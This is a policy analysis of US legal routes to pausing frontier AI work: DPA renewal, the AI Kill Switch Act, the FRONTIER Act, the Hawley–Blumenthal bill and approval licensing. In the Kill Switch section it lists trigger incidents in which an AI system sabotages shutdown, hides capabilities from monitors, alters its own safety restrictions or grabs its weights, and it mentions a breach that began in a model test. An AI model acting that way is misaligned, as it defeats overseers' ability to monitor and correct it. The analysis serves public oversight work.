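Section 4558 is the most useful of these for a slowdown because labs could still agree to pause together after December 11, with the government's approval, even if Congress let the rest of the act lapse. If it did lapse, officials would lose the power to issue new rated orders, allocate chips or demand information about training runs.

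Existing rated contracts would continue during a lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to ordinary ones, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under an already rated contract that lets them buy as needed. Officials who expected a lapse could therefore sign a large, open-ended rated contract for computing time before the deadline and order from it afterward.

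A direct cap on training would be much harder to keep in force, because it isn't a contract. If the president used the allocation power on December 1 to cap training for 180 days, that power would expire ten days later. A lab could then argue that the cap no longer bound it.

Congress could also renew the DPA in a weaker form. H.R. 7688 would extend it to September 30, 2031, but limit Title I, which covers rated orders and allocations, to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The bill had no Senate counterpart by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

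The president could satisfy the new condition for an AI order by declaring a national emergency, but Congress could then use the fast track to try to end that emergency. Congress can't use the fast track against a DPA order today.

Members of the House also proposed changing the DPA through the defense authorization act. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. That would allow about 18 months of chip rationing, enough for the shorter end of the one to three years that Greenblatt's Plan B needs. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would extend the DPA to 2031 without other changes.

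### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

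The revenue test could exclude new models, because a model released in June would have had no revenue in the previous year. The government could argue that the whole product line counts as one "technology", so that revenue from the old version of ChatGPT counts toward the new one, but the text doesn't settle this. The act might also exclude a lab that only publishes its weights for download, unless downloading counts as a "similar mechanism" to an online service.

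The secretary can issue an order only after determining that one of these incidents has occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
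- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

Three of the four require no physical or financial harm, so officials could act on early signs of trouble. But they couldn't act on a forecast, because the incident must already have happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

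This last condition is a problem for a case like the Hugging Face breach. The breach began in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The government could argue that an attack on another company's real servers is outside the test, even if it began there. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill has no such requirement for "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say its evaluation qualified as that.

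The coverage tests would cause more trouble. They exclude the unreleased model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public only that month, so the company had earned nothing from it in 2025.

The breach probably affected the bill's timing more than its text. The draft is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) presented the bill and the breach together, but the sponsors couldn't have designed the text around facts that OpenAI hadn't yet published.

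Homeland Security could close part of the gap by regulation. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after, partly to include companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. The secretary would have no similar power over the definition of an incident, so the exclusion for testing would remain. The 90-day deadline would be hard to meet, because ordinary rulemaking takes seven or eight months.

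### What a kill switch order could stop

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could make a company cut off particular users, end all access, stop inference (running the model to produce answers) or shut the system down. Under the bill, when officials write rules about what companies must be able to do, they would also consider milder steps, such as slowing the system's responses, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers back to an earlier version.

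An order to stop inference would apply to a lab's own staff as well as its customers. It could therefore stop a released model from helping with AI research, and it would interrupt reinforcement learning on that model. But the lab could train a new model on the same chips, because the act doesn't cover models that nobody outside the company can use. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

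The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn its users where practical, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then verify this, with a visit if necessary.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order, so a shutdown could last until the secretary lifted it or a court found it unlawful or disproportionate.

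### Whether a lab would pay the fine

The maximum civil penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. That is about 11% of what a lab with annual revenue of $65 billion, slightly below Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, takes in each day.

If the order shut down everything the lab sold, obeying would cost it all $178 million of its daily revenue, while defying the order would cost $20 million a day in fines, or $7.3 billion a year. On these figures alone, a lab would do better to pay the fines if the system brought in much more than $7.3 billion a year. The penalty would deter a company near the bill's revenue threshold but might not deter the largest labs.

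Homeland Security would also have to give the lab notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing the fine, and consider whether the lab had acted in good faith. A lab that corrected a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it wouldn't count as having violated the act. The exception makes sense for a lab whose shutdown software fails by accident, but a lab that wanted to delay might claim it too.

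The government would do better to ask the attorney general to sue. The bill allows a court to grant "appropriate relief", which presumably includes an injunction backed by penalties for contempt. The bill has no prison terms.

### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill, would let the commerce secretary stop a training run by suspending or restricting a lab's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. This would fill the gap left by export controls and the AI Kill Switch Act.

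Most of the bill concerns disclosure and outside checks. Labs with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed organization to assess their safety measures. It would review internal use as well as public release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

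The secretary could act on a risk before anyone was hurt. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone build a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means "present or impending", which leaves room to argue about how soon the danger must be.

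The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. It would take effect as soon as the lab received it. The lab would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if there wasn't time. The order could last up to 45 days, during which the lab could demand a hearing.

To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it without limit by making a new finding each time. If the provisional order ran its full 45 days, a year-long suspension would need a final order and three renewals. A three-year suspension would need 11 renewals, compared with two for an IEEPA emergency.

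Under the FRONTIER Act, courts couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the Act itself was unconstitutional. In the earlier disputes over government orders, challengers who won a suspension typically got it 19 days after they sued. The Act could therefore give officials several weeks with little risk of court interference, which they can't count on now.

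A lab could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could suspend the order only after finding that it was arbitrary or unlawful. This seems stricter than the usual test for a preliminary injunction, which requires the challenger to show that it will probably win. The major questions doctrine would also be much less of a threat, because the words "development" and "internal use" name the activities Congress would be letting officials restrict.

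The bill has a weak point at the start of a training run, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the earlier example, a lab trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 145 days, so the run wouldn't pass the threshold until about day 29. The lab could argue that until then it had no frontier model to suspend. The government could point out that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

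The threshold could also become outdated if better algorithms let a lab build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

An order suspending a model would also cover fine-tuned versions of it, merges with other models, and later models that the lab trained in substantial part on its outputs. To suspend a model that the lab trained independently, officials would have to list it in an order and have evidence about that model's own risk. Section 8 would therefore work well for stopping one dangerous model, but an official who wanted all the labs to slow down for two years so researchers could catch up would have trouble showing an imminent catastrophe at each one.

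The bill would also take powers away. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a lab's models because of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. They couldn't use the DPA, IEEPA or export controls for that purpose unless those laws expressly referred to section 8. They might still be able to use export controls to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service, but the lab would ask a judge to decide whether that was the real reason.

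The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That is half the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum and about 6% of the example lab's daily revenue. But anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make labs submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a new testing programme at the Energy Department. Labs would have to hand over code, weights and training information on request, and couldn't release a model without taking part. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025.

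As introduced, the bill requires labs to take part in the testing but doesn't clearly require their models to pass. It wouldn't stop labs from training models or using them internally. The department would have to propose permanent rules to Congress, including options for dealing with superintelligence as drastic as nationalization, but most of the rules couldn't take effect unless Congress passed another law.

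The minimum fine for releasing a model without taking part in the testing is $1 million a day, less than 1% of the example lab's daily revenue. The test results could still help officials who had another power to act on them.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it stop training? | Only further training of a covered, released model | Yes | No |
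| Could it stop internal use? | Only for a covered, released model | Yes | No |
| What lets officials act? | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | Release without taking part in testing |
| How long could an order last? | No set limit | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Until the lab takes part |
| Daily civil fine | Up to $20 million | Up to $10 million per violation | At least $1 million |
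| Fine as a share of $178 million | 11% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Prison for defying an order | None | Up to 10 years | None |

The September 2026 bills to pause work on the most advanced systems go further than any of these. They would ban training by law, so officials wouldn't have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

### How a licensing statute would work

Congress could instead require labs to get permission before they train or release a model. Researchers call this approval regulation, and the best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes that AI companies need approval before a large training run and again before deployment.

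A lab would first apply to train a model above a size set in the statute. The application would describe the planned number of operations, the data centres, the security of the weights, the tests the lab would run during training, and the results that would make it stop. The regulator could approve the plan, reject it or attach conditions, such as a pause for testing after every 10²⁶ operations.

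The statute would need a deadline for the regulator's decision and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people can start 30 days after applying unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. The same rule for AI would protect labs from a slow or understaffed agency, but it would let a dangerous training run start before the agency had finished reviewing the application. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, the regulator could slow the industry by reviewing applications slowly.

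After training, the lab would submit its test results and apply for a second licence. This licence would have to cover internal use as well as release, because a law that covers only release leaves the lab free to use the model internally. Researchers would still need some access to the model to test it, so the statute might let a small group study it under supervision but ban using it to build the next model.

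A lab that was refused a licence would normally appeal inside the agency and then go to court. Licensing gives the government an important advantage there over emergency orders. A judge can suspend an emergency order, and the lab can go back to training, but suspending a refusal doesn't give the lab a licence. The judge would usually send the application back to the agency, and the lab would have to wait.

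For licensing to slow labs down, the regulator would have to refuse some applications, or Congress would have to limit the size of the training runs the regulator could approve. Review time alone wouldn't necessarily delay a lab. If each review took 60 days, a lab could apply 60 days before its chips were ready and lose no time. With a size limit, if labs would otherwise make their largest run four times bigger every year and the law only let it double, they would need two years to reach the size they would have reached in one. The delay in capabilities would be smaller if better algorithms let labs get more out of each run.

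### Objections to licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued for years that innovators shouldn't need permission to try something new. Applied to AI, his argument is that a regulator will tend to delay models too much, because it is blamed for harmful models it approves but rarely for useful ones it delays. This is a serious drawback, especially if the delayed models would have helped with medicine or computer security. People who want a slowdown, though, want the law to make the regulator cautious, and the two sides disagree because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is.

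Critics also worry that licensing would help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and may help write the rules. A high threshold for requiring a licence would partly address this. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors says it covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A startup that spends $10 million on training would not need a licence. But the rules could still discourage a company from challenging the leaders, and a cap on the size of training runs would make it harder for anyone to overtake them by spending more.

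The regulator might also not know what to test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. A pill stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing a model and customers build it into other products. Researchers also don't know all the ways a model could cause harm. A regulator could at least check things that are easier to measure, such as whether thieves could steal the weights or whether the lab can shut the model down. It couldn't honestly certify that a model was safe, but a licence might make the public think it had.

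The hardest objection to answer is that a US licensing statute wouldn't bind Chinese labs. If American companies are only a couple of months ahead, as in *AI 2027*, a statute that delayed them by a year would give up the lead. Congress could let the regulator loosen the limits if a foreign rival was catching up, but labs would then constantly lobby the regulator to find that one was. The objection is much weaker if China has agreed to similar limits, and a licensing statute could then help enforce the agreement in the US.

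### The December session

Congress is much more likely to extend the DPA in December than to pass any of these AI bills. The September stopgap that extended it passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Members voted mainly to keep the government open, but few saw the DPA extension as a reason to vote no. Renewal also has support from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Scott, a Republican, sponsored the renewal that Congress included in the previous defense authorization act, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025).

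The next extension may be short. In *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Legal 500 expected either a large year-end package or another stopgap into early 2027, and didn't rule out a partial shutdown. It also reported that by November 17, disputes over military spending and Iran had put both defense funding and the defense authorization act in doubt. If both bills stalled, the DPA could lapse again even though hardly anyone in Congress wanted it to.

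The AI bills have made little progress. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors (nine Democrats and two Republicans) for the AI Kill Switch Act as of October 5, but no recorded votes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows three sponsors from each party and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. Supporters could try to attach either bill to the defense authorization act, but its negotiators already have more disputes than they have time to settle.

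Any bill expires if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it has to start over.

### Under Democratic majorities

From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in either chamber. They could hold hearings, demand documents and put spending limits into funding bills. They could also stop the House from suspending the fast-track process for ending national emergencies. All of this would make it easier to challenge a slowdown order they thought Trump was using to punish a company.

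Creating a new power to slow down AI companies would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. His June order ruled out mandatory licensing under the government's review of new models, so he would probably resist a licensing statute. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

Of the bills that could stop training, the FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing. It has equal support from both parties, and it would stop states from imposing new safety disclosure and auditing duties on AI developers, as many Republicans want. That provision could lose Democratic votes, particularly from states that have passed such laws. Trump might accept a power that his commerce secretary would control, or he might object to giving up the other powers he could use against a lab.

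A serious AI accident could quickly change these calculations. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on new regulations, so the secretary could presumably issue an order on the day the bill became law. But both that section and the AI Kill Switch Act provide that the secretary "may" act, so if Congress passed either bill over Trump's objections, his cabinet would still decide whether to use the power.
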